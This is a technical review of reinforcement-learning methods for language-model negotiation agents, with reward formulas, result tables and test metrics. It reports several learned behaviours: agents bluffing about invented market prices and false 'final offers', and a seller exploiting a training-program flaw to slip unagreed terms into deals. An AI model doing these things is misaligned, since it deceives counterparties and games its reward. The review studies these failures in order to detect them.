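Hua and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the agent. A second network predicts the agent's score, and the agent's choices become more probable when the actual score is higher than predicted. The agent receives a single reward at the end, which depends only on its own outcome.

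In Deal or No Deal, the reward is an S-shaped function of the agent's points. If $z$ is the agent's score divided by 10, the reward is

$$r(z)=\frac{\sigma\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The reference point $m$ is the agent's best score among Pareto-optimal deals in which neither side would rather have the other's items. If no such deal exists, the program uses the Pareto-optimal deal that comes closest to meeting this condition. The curve is steepest at $m$, so a small difference in score changes the reward most near that point.

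Although its reference point is fair, the S-shaped reward can encourage slightly more greed than plain points do. In the earlier scenario with one book, three hats and a ball, the 7-to-6 deal sets $m$ to 0.7 for Alice. That deal earns her a reward of 0.60, while taking everything earns 1. If Bob always accepts the 7-to-6 deal, demanding everything gives Alice a higher expected reward if he accepts that demand more than 60% of the time. With plain points, he would have to accept it more than 70% of the time.

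### Why haggling over prices needed examples

PPO alone did not improve the untrained model on Craigslist. The untrained buyer opened below its target price in 3% of negotiations, so PPO had few low openings to reinforce. After the supervised stage, the buyer opened below its target in 71% of negotiations.

Hua and colleagues express each offer as a position between the buyer's target and the listing price. The table converts their averages into dollars for an item listed at $275, with a buyer's target of $209. Each later column covers only the negotiations that lasted that long.

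| Buyer | 1st offer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| Supervised stage only | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| Supervised stage, then PPO | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

According to Hua and colleagues, PPO made the buyer concede more slowly. This is true of the first step, where the buyer with PPO conceded $50 and the imitation-only buyer conceded $60. But the imitation-only buyer almost stopped conceding after its second offer, while the buyer with PPO continued and had conceded more in total by its fourth. So on average, the buyer with PPO did not get stuck on one demand, unlike the Stanford dialogue-act agent on the original Craigslist task.

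In one negotiation with these prices, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275, for a score of 0. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190, for a score of 1. Paying $209 would also have scored 1, because the reward stops rising at the target price. This cap removes one incentive for greed, but the agent still benefits from opening low, which leaves it room to raise its offer.

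The supervised checkpoint scored 0.397 on Craigslist, so the supervised stage accounts for about 30% of the total gain there. Hua and colleagues found that training on Craigslist also raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, without any practice on Marketplace. The supervised Craigslist checkpoint had already reached 0.444 on Marketplace, so the supervised stage accounts for most of that gain.

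Richer training examples narrowed the gap further. In a separate experiment without reinforcement learning, GPT-5.2 wrote examples that included a guess at the other side's preferences and a prediction of its next move. Training on the actions alone raised the average score over four tasks from 0.454 to 0.500, and adding the guesses and predictions raised it to 0.546. On Craigslist, the fuller examples raised the score from 0.295 to 0.552, close to the 0.583 reached with both stages. Asking the untrained model to write such predictions lowered its average to 0.353.

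### "Final offer" and invented market prices

The buyer's wording in the Craigslist task changed with each training stage. Before training, the buyer mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages. The supervised stage cut this to 1.0% and raised references to market prices or comparable items from 3.7% to 29.6%.

The buyer had no information about comparable prices, so it made up some of these references. Hua and colleagues call this bluffing and treat it as a limitation. The rise came with the supervised stage, which suggests that the agent learned this from its examples. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, attributed their agents' feigned interest in worthless items to reward.

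After PPO, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of the Craigslist buyer's messages. A summary of four tasks in the same paper lists commitment language at 23% for the Craigslist task, and Hua and colleagues don't explain the difference.

| Task | Untrained | Imitation only | After PPO | PPO started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 3% | 3% | 23% | supervised checkpoint |
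| Job Interview | 2% | 7% | 43% | supervised checkpoint |
| CaSiNo | 1% | 4% | 11% | untrained model |
| Deal or No Deal | 2% | 23% | 2% | untrained model |

The Job Interview figure comes from a checkpoint with a supervised start, although the main agent for that task had none. In CaSiNo, reward produced firm language without a supervised stage. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, imitation made the agent talk more firmly, while the agent trained with PPO rarely used firm language and still got better results.

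A buyer can be firm without badgering, for example by politely announcing a final offer once and then leaving. In Craigslist, courteous language fell from 53% of messages to 15% after the supervised stage, then rose back to 51% after PPO. But "final offer" can also become a stock phrase that works because the simulated seller gives in to it. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often the buyer made another offer after a supposedly final one, which Hua and colleagues do not report.

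### What the imitation-only versions reveal

Hua and colleagues also trained imitation-only versions for tasks in which the main agent had no supervised stage. In CaSiNo, the imitation-only agent conceded too much in 29.4% of games, compared with 17.3% for the untrained model and 13.6% for the agent trained with PPO. So imitating a model can make an agent concede too much, as imitating human dialogues did in 2017.

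In Deal or No Deal, the imitation-only agent more often negotiated without making progress than the agent trained with PPO. It failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of games, compared with 0.5% for the PPO agent. The untrained model sometimes proposed nearly the same division repeatedly until its partner walked away, and at other times it gave in after one refusal. In one game, it accepted a single book, although books were worth nothing to it and hats and balls were worth 5 points each.

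PPO made outright refusal more common. The untrained models rejected an offer in at most 3% of their actions. After PPO, the share rose to about 14% in Deal or No Deal and 20% in Job Interview. The agents usually gave a reason or a counter-offer with the rejection.

Hua and colleagues conclude that supervised data widens an agent's range of behaviour and that reinforcement learning then selects what is useful. The Craigslist results support this, because reinforcement learning there started from the supervised model. The CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal results can't show this selection, because their PPO agents started from the untrained model and never learned the imitated behaviour. Those results compare two alternative ways of training the same model.

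### Bilateral trade with private limits

In Bergemann and colleagues' game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. If the buyer's maximum is higher than the seller's minimum, the price determines how they split the difference, called the surplus. If it is lower, no price suits both, and they should walk away. Agents can write free text, but they make formal offers through commands, so a program can tell exactly what each side has offered.

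The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the supervised stage, they split each DeepSeek-R1 negotiation into turns and trained the model to produce each turn from everything said before it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model played buyer or seller at random against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed.

The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It runs several negotiations from the same starting point, here eight, and compares their rewards. The credit for negotiation $i$ is

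$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ is the average of the group and $\sigma_R$ is the group's standard deviation. Every token in a negotiation with positive credit becomes more probable, and every token in one with negative credit less so. An easy item doesn't make an agent look skilful, because the comparison is with other attempts at the same item. GRPO therefore needs no second network to predict the score. Bergemann and colleagues limited the size of each update and added a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

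The reward had four parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{share}}$$

The first two parts of the reward are for commands that are well formed and run without errors. The third part falls if the agent accepts a worse deal than one it rejected earlier, or makes an offer that is worse for the other side than one the other side already refused. The last part is the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal.

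Suppose a seller can't go below $1,100 and the buyer can't go above $850. A seller who walks away gets 1.5 points if its commands and offers are in order. A seller who sells at $850 also gets 1.5, because a sale at a loss counts as a zero share, with no further deduction.

### Deal rate and surplus after each stage

The table shows each agent before training, after the supervised stage, and after reinforcement learning. It covers negotiations with GPT-4.1 in which a good deal was possible. Bergemann and colleagues average the agent's share over agreed deals only, so the last column multiplies that share by the deal rate to count negotiations without a deal as zero.

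| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus, deals only | Share of surplus, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, whose own sellers had no supervised training on dialogues, summarises the reinforcement learning stage as recovering deal rate "while eroding surplus". This agrees with the original paper and with three of the four rows. For the 8B buyer, however, reinforcement learning lowered both the deal rate and the surplus. (The original gives two different starting deal rates for this buyer, but the gain it reports for the supervised stage matches the 70% used here.)

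Reinforcement learning looks worse in the last column than in the summary. With failures counted as zero, three of the four agents earned less after reinforcement learning than before. Only the 14B seller gained, because its supervised version had turned down half of the deals it could have made. The pattern was the same against o3-mini, which the agents had not trained against.

The supervised agents bargained hard, unlike the imitation models trained on human dialogues, and they stayed firm in unfamiliar conditions. On the cheapest items against o3-mini, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus rose from 1.8% to 31.5% with supervised training, then fell to 6.9% after reinforcement learning. But hard bargaining can waste value for both sides, as when the supervised 14B seller failed to reach a deal with a buyer who could have paid enough.

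The supervised stage also helped the smaller seller, an 8B model, recognise when no acceptable price existed. In such negotiations with o3-mini, it sold at a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after supervised training and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never made this mistake at any stage.

### Why the second stage undid the first

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward. Walking away always earns a share of zero, while a deal can earn more, so the reward favours making a deal. It also gives the seller no reason to prefer walking away to selling at a loss. They suggest adding an explicit penalty for such sales.

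This explains the sales at a loss better than it explains the lost surplus. The final column of the table gives the average of the last part of the reward, and the supervised agents scored higher on it in three of four cases. An algorithm that maximised this part alone should have kept them firm. Hua and colleagues' Craigslist reward also gave nothing for a failed negotiation, and their buyer became firmer.

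GRPO's scaling may have contributed. If four of eight negotiations fail with 1.5 points and the other four end in deals worth 1.9, each deal gets a credit of 1. If the deals are worth only 1.55, the credit is still 1, because the standard deviation shrinks with the gap between the scores. GRPO can therefore reinforce a barely profitable deal as strongly as a good one. The points for well-formed commands may also have mattered, but Bergemann and colleagues did not vary these parts separately.

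The agents also ended up very close to the untrained models, even though the KL penalty was meant to keep them near the supervised ones. Bergemann and colleagues did not run GRPO directly on the untrained models, so it is unclear whether the supervised stage had any lasting benefit. GRPO doesn't always need a supervised stage. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter buyer learned to open low from reward alone, although its very low offers then caused a temporary deadlock in training.

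### No tests with people

Neither study reports negotiations with people, though Hua and colleagues' software can connect human players, and Bergemann and colleagues list negotiating with people as a next step. Testing against o3-mini shows that an agent hasn't merely learned the weaknesses of GPT-4.1. But the two language models may share weaknesses that people don't have, such as giving in to a firm tone.

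We therefore can't tell from these results how often people would accept the agents' terms. A human seller might walk away from an opening offer far below the asking price, or realise that the buyer had invented a market price and stop trusting them. The tests of Facebook's 2017 agents showed that deal rates in simulation don't predict deal rates with people.

Such tests are feasible with current language models. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language-model agents through a website, in 89 sessions of one exercise and 55 of another. About 92% of the sessions in each exercise ended in a deal. Those agents had not gone through either of the training procedures described here, so their deal rate can't replace the missing tests.

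## Language models trained on reward without negotiation dialogues, 2026

Because a general-purpose language model already writes fluently, a designer can skip the supervised stage and train it on reward from the start. Models trained this way have mostly kept writing grammatically and still reach deals with simulated partners. But in some runs they again repeated stock phrases, made stubborn demands and reached lopsided deals, most clearly when the training steps were too large or when both negotiators were learning.

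### A buyer trained only on the price

Liu and colleagues, in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to buy products from Amazon listings. A fixed copy of the same model played the seller. The buyer has a budget $B$, the seller has a private cost $C$, and a deal at price $P$ earns the buyer

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

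The buyer gets a reward of 1 if it buys at the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its full budget or the negotiation fails. It gets −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the required format. Some budgets are below the seller's cost, and in those cases the buyer should walk away.

The penalty for exceeding the budget, which Bergemann and colleagues' reward lacked, worked well. The buyer exceeded its budget in 10.4% of negotiations before training and 0.1% afterwards.

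The buyer had no supervised stage and no KL penalty, but it started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its prompt included an example of a buyer offering $10 for an item listed at $15. The prompt also told it not to repeat sentences from earlier in the conversation, so any variety in its wording can't be attributed to general pretraining alone.

Liu and colleagues describe four phases of training over 60 updates, with each update based on 512 negotiations. During the first 12 updates, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply from near its budget. Between updates 12 and 20, they were so low that the seller kept walking away, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly and made more deals. After update 30, its opening offers fell again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

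The recovery fits Chawla and colleagues' finding that a selfish agent can learn to concede when it trains with a resistant partner. This seller could quit, and the training program blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to "advanced persuasion", but their printed example offers limited support. The seller lists a cologne at $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then revealed its full budget and paid it, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer tried $25, the seller asked for $35, and they settled at $30 after the buyer called that its best offer, for a reward of about 0.79.

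The seller had named the final price in its first reply, so the buyer's low opening offer may have affected the price more than the later bargaining did. The buyer also bluffed that it could "go no higher" than $30.

Liu and colleagues also cite longer conversations in the last phase as evidence of persuasion. But for products on which a deal was possible, conversations were longest around update 20 and then settled at a shorter length. The researchers could test the effect of persuasion directly by keeping the buyer's offers and replacing its arguments with neutral wording.

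### How the buyer did against other sellers

The table compares the trained buyer with the strongest of the other buyers, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting. The last three sellers are the Qwen3 model prompted to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. For two of these sellers, the paper gives two different rewards for GPT-5.4, and the table shows both.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | GPT-5.4's reward | Trained buyer's deal rate | GPT-5.4's deal rate |
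|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 75% | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | 77% | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 or 0.23 | 73% | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 or 0.03 | 40% | 7% |

The trained buyer's gains came largely at the seller's expense. In deals with the seller used in training, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 24% before training to 84% after. The trained buyer also closed more deals, 92% compared with 73%, but the seller's average share over all negotiations, with failures counted as zero, fell from about 56% to 15%.

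Liu and colleagues emphasise that their buyer beat models more than ten times its size, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters and earned 0.34 against the same seller. They had not trained any of the larger models on this game, so the comparison shows the value of training on the task. A larger model with the same training might do better still.

The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training, so it hadn't merely learned Qwen3's weaknesses. The size of its lead is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both its average reward and its average share of the surplus in completed deals. The two can't be equal if a quarter of the negotiations failed and earned nothing. If 0.408 is the share in completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

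Liu and colleagues also overstate the trained buyer's results against hostile sellers. They say it took more than three times GPT-5.4's share from the insulting seller and more than eight times its share from the unyielding one, but in the paper's detailed results these ratios are about two and four.

The trained buyer reached a deal with the unyielding seller in 40% of negotiations, compared with under 1% for the untrained buyer. This is the best evidence that training did not produce a buyer that only repeats its demand. But all three hostile sellers were versions of the training partner, and no people took part in the tests.

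### Sellers of four sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, to act as sellers. Each seller negotiates a contract with 7 to 10 terms with a buyer. On terms such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. On others, each side has its own preferred option, so both can gain by conceding the terms that matter less to them.

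The value of a contract to the seller, $U$, runs from 0 for the worst possible contract to 1 for the best. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}U & \text{with a deal}\\ -0.3 & \text{without one}\end{cases}\;-\;0.05f\;-\;0.05d$$

where $f$ is the share of the seller's turns with an unreadable command, and $d$ rises from 0 to 1 over the last three of the twelve rounds.

The penalty for failure encourages the seller to settle. Suppose the buyer offers terms worth 0.5, and the seller could hold out for 0.8 at the risk of getting no deal. Holding out has the higher expected reward if the buyer gives in more than 73% of the time. Without the penalty, the threshold would be 63%.

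Other parts of the design favour persistence. Delay carries no penalty for the first nine rounds. The only formal commands are to make a counter-offer or to accept, so the buyer has no command for leaving early. Its prompt also includes the statement that any deal above its minimum is better than none.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained the sellers with GRPO against fixed copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, using no negotiation dialogues and a KL penalty of 0.04. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations, one for each combination of 64 sets of scenarios, nine types of contract and two buyers. The test buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, were not used in training, though Terra belongs to the same model family as the training buyers. The test score is the value of the deal, or −0.3 if there is no deal.

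| Model size | Before training | Shared learning rate | Gain at shared rate | Three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

Tabacof and Joglekar calculated the gains before rounding the scores. They ran each setting only once, so their uncertainty ranges reflect the choice of scenarios but not variation between training runs. The two smallest models also have a different design from the others, so size alone may not explain the pattern. The gains at the shared rate were all between −0.003 and +0.032 on used-car sales, the one type of contract they left out of training.

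At these two learning rates, the three larger sellers closed more than 99% of their negotiations. The smallest seller's score stayed flat at the shared rate, although its deals became slightly more valuable and its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%.

The largest sellers learned to start with high demands. At three times the shared rate, the 31-billion-parameter seller proposed specific terms in 99.7% of its first messages, up from 26.0% before training. Those terms would have earned it 0.757 on average, but the deals it reached were worth 0.135 less, so it made concessions after its opening demand.

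Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they did not test a scripted seller that makes one offer and waits for the buyer to accept it, so we can't tell how much a simpler strategy would have earned.

At the shared rate, buyers lost about 0.9 points for every point the two largest sellers gained. At three times that rate, buyers lost only about half a point for every point the sellers gained, and the combined value of the deals rose. Faster training therefore did not always make a seller greedier.

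### The failure at ten times the learning rate

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller at ten times the shared rate. Its score rose by 0.050, the largest gain at that size, but its language and bargaining worsened. The last column of the table gives the seller's score with Terra minus its score with Sonnet.

| Smallest seller | Score | Deal rate | Value per deal | Turns starting "I appreciate" | Difference between buyers |
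|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.422 | 93.9% | 0.469 | 16.1% | 0.051 |
| Three times the shared rate | 0.460 | 94.8% | 0.501 | 17.5% | 0.032 |
| Ten times the shared rate | 0.473 | 87.6% | 0.582 | 53.4% | 0.175 |

In 91.6% of its turns, this seller leaked part of its action code into its message to the buyer, usually as a stray square bracket. It also sent 131 unfilled placeholders, including one where it should have stated its specialty. The training penalty covered only commands that the program couldn't read, which made up 2.8% of the seller's turns in the tests, so most of the leaks would not have been penalized.

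The trained seller was also stubborn, as earlier agents had been. In negotiations that failed, it repeated one refusal to concede through all twelve of its turns. In scenarios where both the trained and untrained sellers reached a deal, the trained seller gained 0.105 points over the untrained one, and the buyer lost the same amount.

The gain came entirely from one buyer, Terra. The trained seller scored 0.112 more than the untrained model with Terra and 0.012 less with Sonnet, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the seller had learned to exploit habits shared by the GPT models. But the test included only one buyer from each family, so the cause could also be something particular to Terra or Sonnet.

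The seller may also have exploited a flaw in the training program. If a seller added terms when it accepted an offer, the program put them into the contract, although the buyer had never agreed to them. In the tests, where such additions had no effect, this seller added terms to 56% of the acceptances that closed a deal, compared with at most 5% for the untrained sellers and those trained at the shared rate. Yarats and Lewis found a similar trick in 2017, when agents appeared to confirm a deal while changing it.

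The KL penalty was weak and did not prevent any of this. With a coefficient of 0.04, the faulty seller's measured divergence of 0.313 from the starting model added only about 0.013 to the training loss. A larger divergence also did not mean worse bargaining. The 31-billion-parameter seller trained at three times the shared rate reached 0.437 and bargained much better.

### Repeated openings in a successful seller

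That 31-billion-parameter seller also relied on stock openings. It began 30.3% of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4% for the version trained at the shared rate, and its three most common openings began 63.7% of its turns. It still closed every negotiation, its deals had a higher combined value, and it scored almost the same with both buyers. Its conversations were shorter, at 7.3 turns compared with 10.7. A seller can therefore repeat its wording and still bargain effectively, but these buyers were models, and people might find the repetition tiresome.

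Tabacof and Joglekar chose this measure after seeing the results. Beforehand, they had planned four checks, covering the deal rate, unreadable commands, conversation length and transcripts they read by hand. The 31-billion-parameter seller passed all four, while the faulty small seller failed three. Two of the 12-billion-parameter sellers repeated their most common opening more often than the 31-billion-parameter seller did, in 37.6% and 39.6% of turns. Tabacof and Joglekar had recorded this as a feature of the training method but later counted the larger seller's lower figure as a failure.

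A second style check flagged conversations in which the seller opened by writing as if it were the buyer. In used-car negotiations, it flagged 78.1% of the 31-billion-parameter seller's conversations, compared with 14.1% for the version trained at the shared rate. But it also flagged 87.5% of the smallest model's conversations before any training, and only 37.5% after the faulty run. A high percentage on this check is therefore weak evidence that reward training damaged a model.

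### Self-play with GPT-3.5, 2024

Liao and colleagues had already trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal through self-play, using no human dialogues in most runs. With the selfish reward, its average self-play score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 and its agreement rate from 6.8% to 96.4%. The model learns only from its better games, so it must sometimes succeed at the start. In preliminary tests, two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, scored points too rarely to improve.

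The improvement against people came from closing more deals rather than better ones. The correlation between scores and the number of training rounds was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 when Liao and colleagues excluded games without a deal.

Under the selfish reward, the model's dialogues also became shorter and used fewer different words. With the summed reward, dialogues became longer and the vocabulary held steady or grew. Self-play did not make the model more deceptive. The share of its messages that GPT-4 judged false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% after training on the selfish reward.

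Liao and colleagues also tried starting with dialogues written by GPT-4 instead of human ones. After two rounds of self-play, the model did about as well as one that started with human dialogues, averaging 5.8 points with people. After a third round, its score fell to 3.6, a much larger drop than the other model's.

### Drift towards greed when both sides learn

Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train both players in three repeated games, with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All of them ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation, every model started fairly cooperative and became less so. In the two games about dividing items, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight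 to greedy play.

In the coin game described earlier, the models told each other honestly which of them valued the coins more, then each claimed all ten. The scoring rule explains why. If the partner claims all ten coins and the model claims $x$, the model receives

$$\frac{10x}{10+x}$$

coins. Claiming five gets it 3.3 coins, and claiming ten gets it 5. A larger claim gets more coins in the current round whatever the partner claims, so the only reason for restraint is what the partner might do in later rounds. When both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 10 points apiece to one model and 1 to the other. This gives the average of 27.5 points that Piche and colleagues observed.

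Cao and colleagues' selfish agents were also both learning, but they compromised when they could see each other's proposals. In that game, refusing a proposal could leave both agents with nothing. Piche and colleagues' models could not refuse a division, so greed never lost them a deal. Their experiment shows that training on reward can weaken the cooperative habits a language model starts with, but it did not test whether this also happens when partners can refuse.

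Prompting did not reliably fix the problem. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to cooperate with cooperative partners and retaliate against greedy ones. With these instructions, the model reciprocated in the prisoner's dilemma but did not reliably cooperate in the two division games.

Language can also break down when both sides learn, as it did when Wang and colleagues' phone sales agent fell into repetitive templates. Piche and colleagues' method, Advantage Alignment, kept most Qwen runs cooperative, but all three Olmo 3 runs failed. After about 400 training steps, Olmo 3's word choices became much more random and its output became malformed. Piche and colleagues had reused the settings they chose for Qwen, so poor tuning may explain the failure, as with the smallest Gemma seller at ten times the shared learning rate.

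## Detecting repetition and unfairness with simulated and human partners

Most of the failures described so far don't show up in an agent's average score against its training partner. Lewis et al. learned how badly insistence could backfire only when people negotiated with their agents. He et al. found stock sentences by counting messages across many chats, and Chawla et al. found deadlock by pairing an agent with a copy of itself. The table lists a signal for each failure and a partner likely to bring it out.

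| Failure | Signal | Test partner | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated proposals | Many proposals are identical to the agent's previous one | A person, a copy of the agent, or any partner that doesn't give in | Whether the demand was fair |
| Stock sentences | A few sentences make up most messages | Any partner, over many conversations | The same demand in new words |
| Lopsided deals | A large gap between the two scores in agreed deals | People or held-out agents | Negotiations that failed because the terms were lopsided |
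| Excessive concession | The partner regularly scores more than the agent | A demanding partner | Even deals that waste points for both sides |
| Gains confined to one partner | The gain from training differs between partners | At least two held-out partners from different model families | Weaknesses that all the test partners share |

### Counting repeated words and repeated demands

An agent can repeat its words, its demands or both, and each needs its own count. For words, let $M$ be the number of messages the agent sent, and let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be the number of times it sent each different sentence, starting with the commonest. The share of the $k$ commonest sentences is

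$$S_k=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_k}{M}$$

He and colleagues' figure of 81.6% for their word agent trained on utility is $S_3$.

This measure treats two sentences as different even if they share all but one word. A finer measure uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words within a message. "I need the ball" contains three runs of two words: "I need", "need the" and "the ball". The distinct n-gram ratio is

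$$D_n=\frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

It falls when an agent reuses phrases.

For demands, let $p_1,\dots,p_m$ be the agent's proposals in one conversation, each written as a division of the items. The repeated-proposal rate is

$$R=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=2}^{m}\mathbf{1}[p_j=p_{j-1}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if a proposal matches the one before it and 0 otherwise.

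Suppose two agents are each dividing one book, three hats and one ball with a partner who keeps refusing. The agents send only these invented messages.

| Message | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i need the ball and the book | i need the ball and the book |
| 2 | i need the ball and the book | you can keep all the hats |
| 3 | i need the ball and the book | my offer is three hats for you |
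| 4 | i need the ball and one hat | just give me the book and ball |

Agent B demands the book and the ball every time. The measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest sentence, $S_1$ | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Distinct two-word runs, $D_2$ | 8/24 = 33% | 22/23 = 96% |
| Repeated-proposal rate, $R$ | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |

Agent A looks far more repetitive on both measures of wording, but it eventually changed its demand, while Agent B kept making the same demand in different words. Lewis and colleagues' agents often behaved like Agent B, so a count of repeated sentences would have missed much of their insistence.

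Four messages are too few to measure repetition reliably. $S_3$ would be 100% for Agent A because it used only two different sentences. The distinct n-gram ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, since common phrases recur. Researchers should therefore compare samples of equal length and include messages that people wrote for the same task.

The repeated-proposal rate also misses an agent that alternates between two greedy demands. Such an agent gets 0%, although counting matches with any earlier proposal would catch it. A high rate isn't always a fault, either. In the badgering transcript from Kwon and colleagues, Bob's repeated offer was far fairer than Alice's repeated demand. Reporting the rate together with the points that each proposal leaves for the partner would show whether an agent is repeating a fair offer or a greedy one.

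### Splitting the average score

When a failed negotiation counts as zero, an agent's expected score is

$$E = a\,v$$

where $a$ is the agreement rate and $v$ is the average value of an agreed deal. Facebook's most aggressive agent, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, averaged 8.0 points in its deals with people but reached agreement only 57.2% of the time, which gives 4.6 points. The agent that used rollouts alone averaged 5.2. To match it at 8.0 points per deal, the aggressive agent needed an agreement rate of 65%.

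The difference between two agents can also be split into a part due to better deals and a part due to fewer of them:

$$a_1v_1-a_2v_2=\bar a\,(v_1-v_2)+\bar v\,(a_1-a_2)$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the two agents' values. The aggressive agent gained about 0.6 points from its better deals and lost about 1.1 points from its extra failures.

The comparison depends on the value of a failed negotiation. If an agent could take a deal worth $w$ elsewhere after failing to agree, its expected score would be $av+(1-a)w$. The two Facebook agents would have equal expected scores at a $w$ of about 4 points, assuming nobody's behaviour changed. Above that, the aggressive agent would do better. Test results should therefore include the value of failure along with the score.

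An average can also hide failures in particular kinds of negotiation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the smallest seller had a flat score at the shared learning rate, but it reached a deal in only 74% to 80% of negotiations on three of the nine contract types, compared with 90% or more on the others.

Averaging only over agreed deals can also mislead, because two agents may have reached agreement in different scenarios. An agent that fails in all the difficult ones can look skilful because the average leaves those failures out. Tabacof and Joglekar therefore compare the value of deals only in scenarios where both versions of a seller closed a deal.

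### Simulated tests from familiar to hostile partners

Simulated tests cost little, so they can screen out poor agents before anyone recruits people. Testing can reasonably start with the partner the agent trained with.

Testing an agent against its **training partner** shows whether training worked at all. A poor result suggests a bug or a badly chosen setting, but a good result is weak evidence of bargaining skill, because the agent can earn points by badgering a partner that gives in.

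Having an agent negotiate with a copy of itself can expose stubbornness. Chawla and colleagues' standard agent rarely reached a deal with its copy. This test is much worse at exposing softness, since Lewis and colleagues' imitation model split the points evenly with its copy but conceded too much to people. It can also miss habits that would confuse a stranger, because the copy shares them.

**Other trained agents** show how much the result depends on the partner. Chawla and colleagues' pairings revealed both deadlocks and compliant partners that stubborn agents could exploit. An agent's lowest average against any partner is worth reporting alongside its overall average, which depends on the choice of partners. Agents from a second training run are useful partners, because the Diplomacy agent DORA did poorly even against agents trained by its own method from a different random start. All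 six of Chawla and colleagues' agents came from one imitation model, so pairing them with each other couldn't reveal a weakness they all inherited.

Held-out partners address that problem if they come from different model families. Tabacof and Joglekar reported results for their two test buyers separately, which showed that their faulty small seller had gained only against Terra. A partner stops being held out if designers use it to pick the best version of an agent. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided this by deciding in advance at which training step to test each seller.

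**A partner that refuses and leaves** makes the last simulated test. A short program can play this part, accepting an unfair demand with a set probability and leaving with another. In the earlier illustration, the agent could make a fair offer worth 5.7 points on average or keep demanding everything for ten turns. Against a partner who accepts the demand 10% of the time per turn, the value of insisting changes quickly with the chance of leaving:

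| Chance that the partner leaves, per turn | Value of insisting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 |
| 3% | 5.8 |
| 4% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.2 |

Insisting stops benefiting the agent once the partner's chance of leaving passes a threshold between 3% and 4%. A simulated partner can seem realistic in most respects and still reward insisting because it almost never leaves. Testing the agent at several leaving rates shows whether it adapts or makes the same demand at all of them.

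The program can also demand everything and refuse to compromise, to test whether the agent concedes too much. An agent that agrees to a deal that gives it nothing fails this test.

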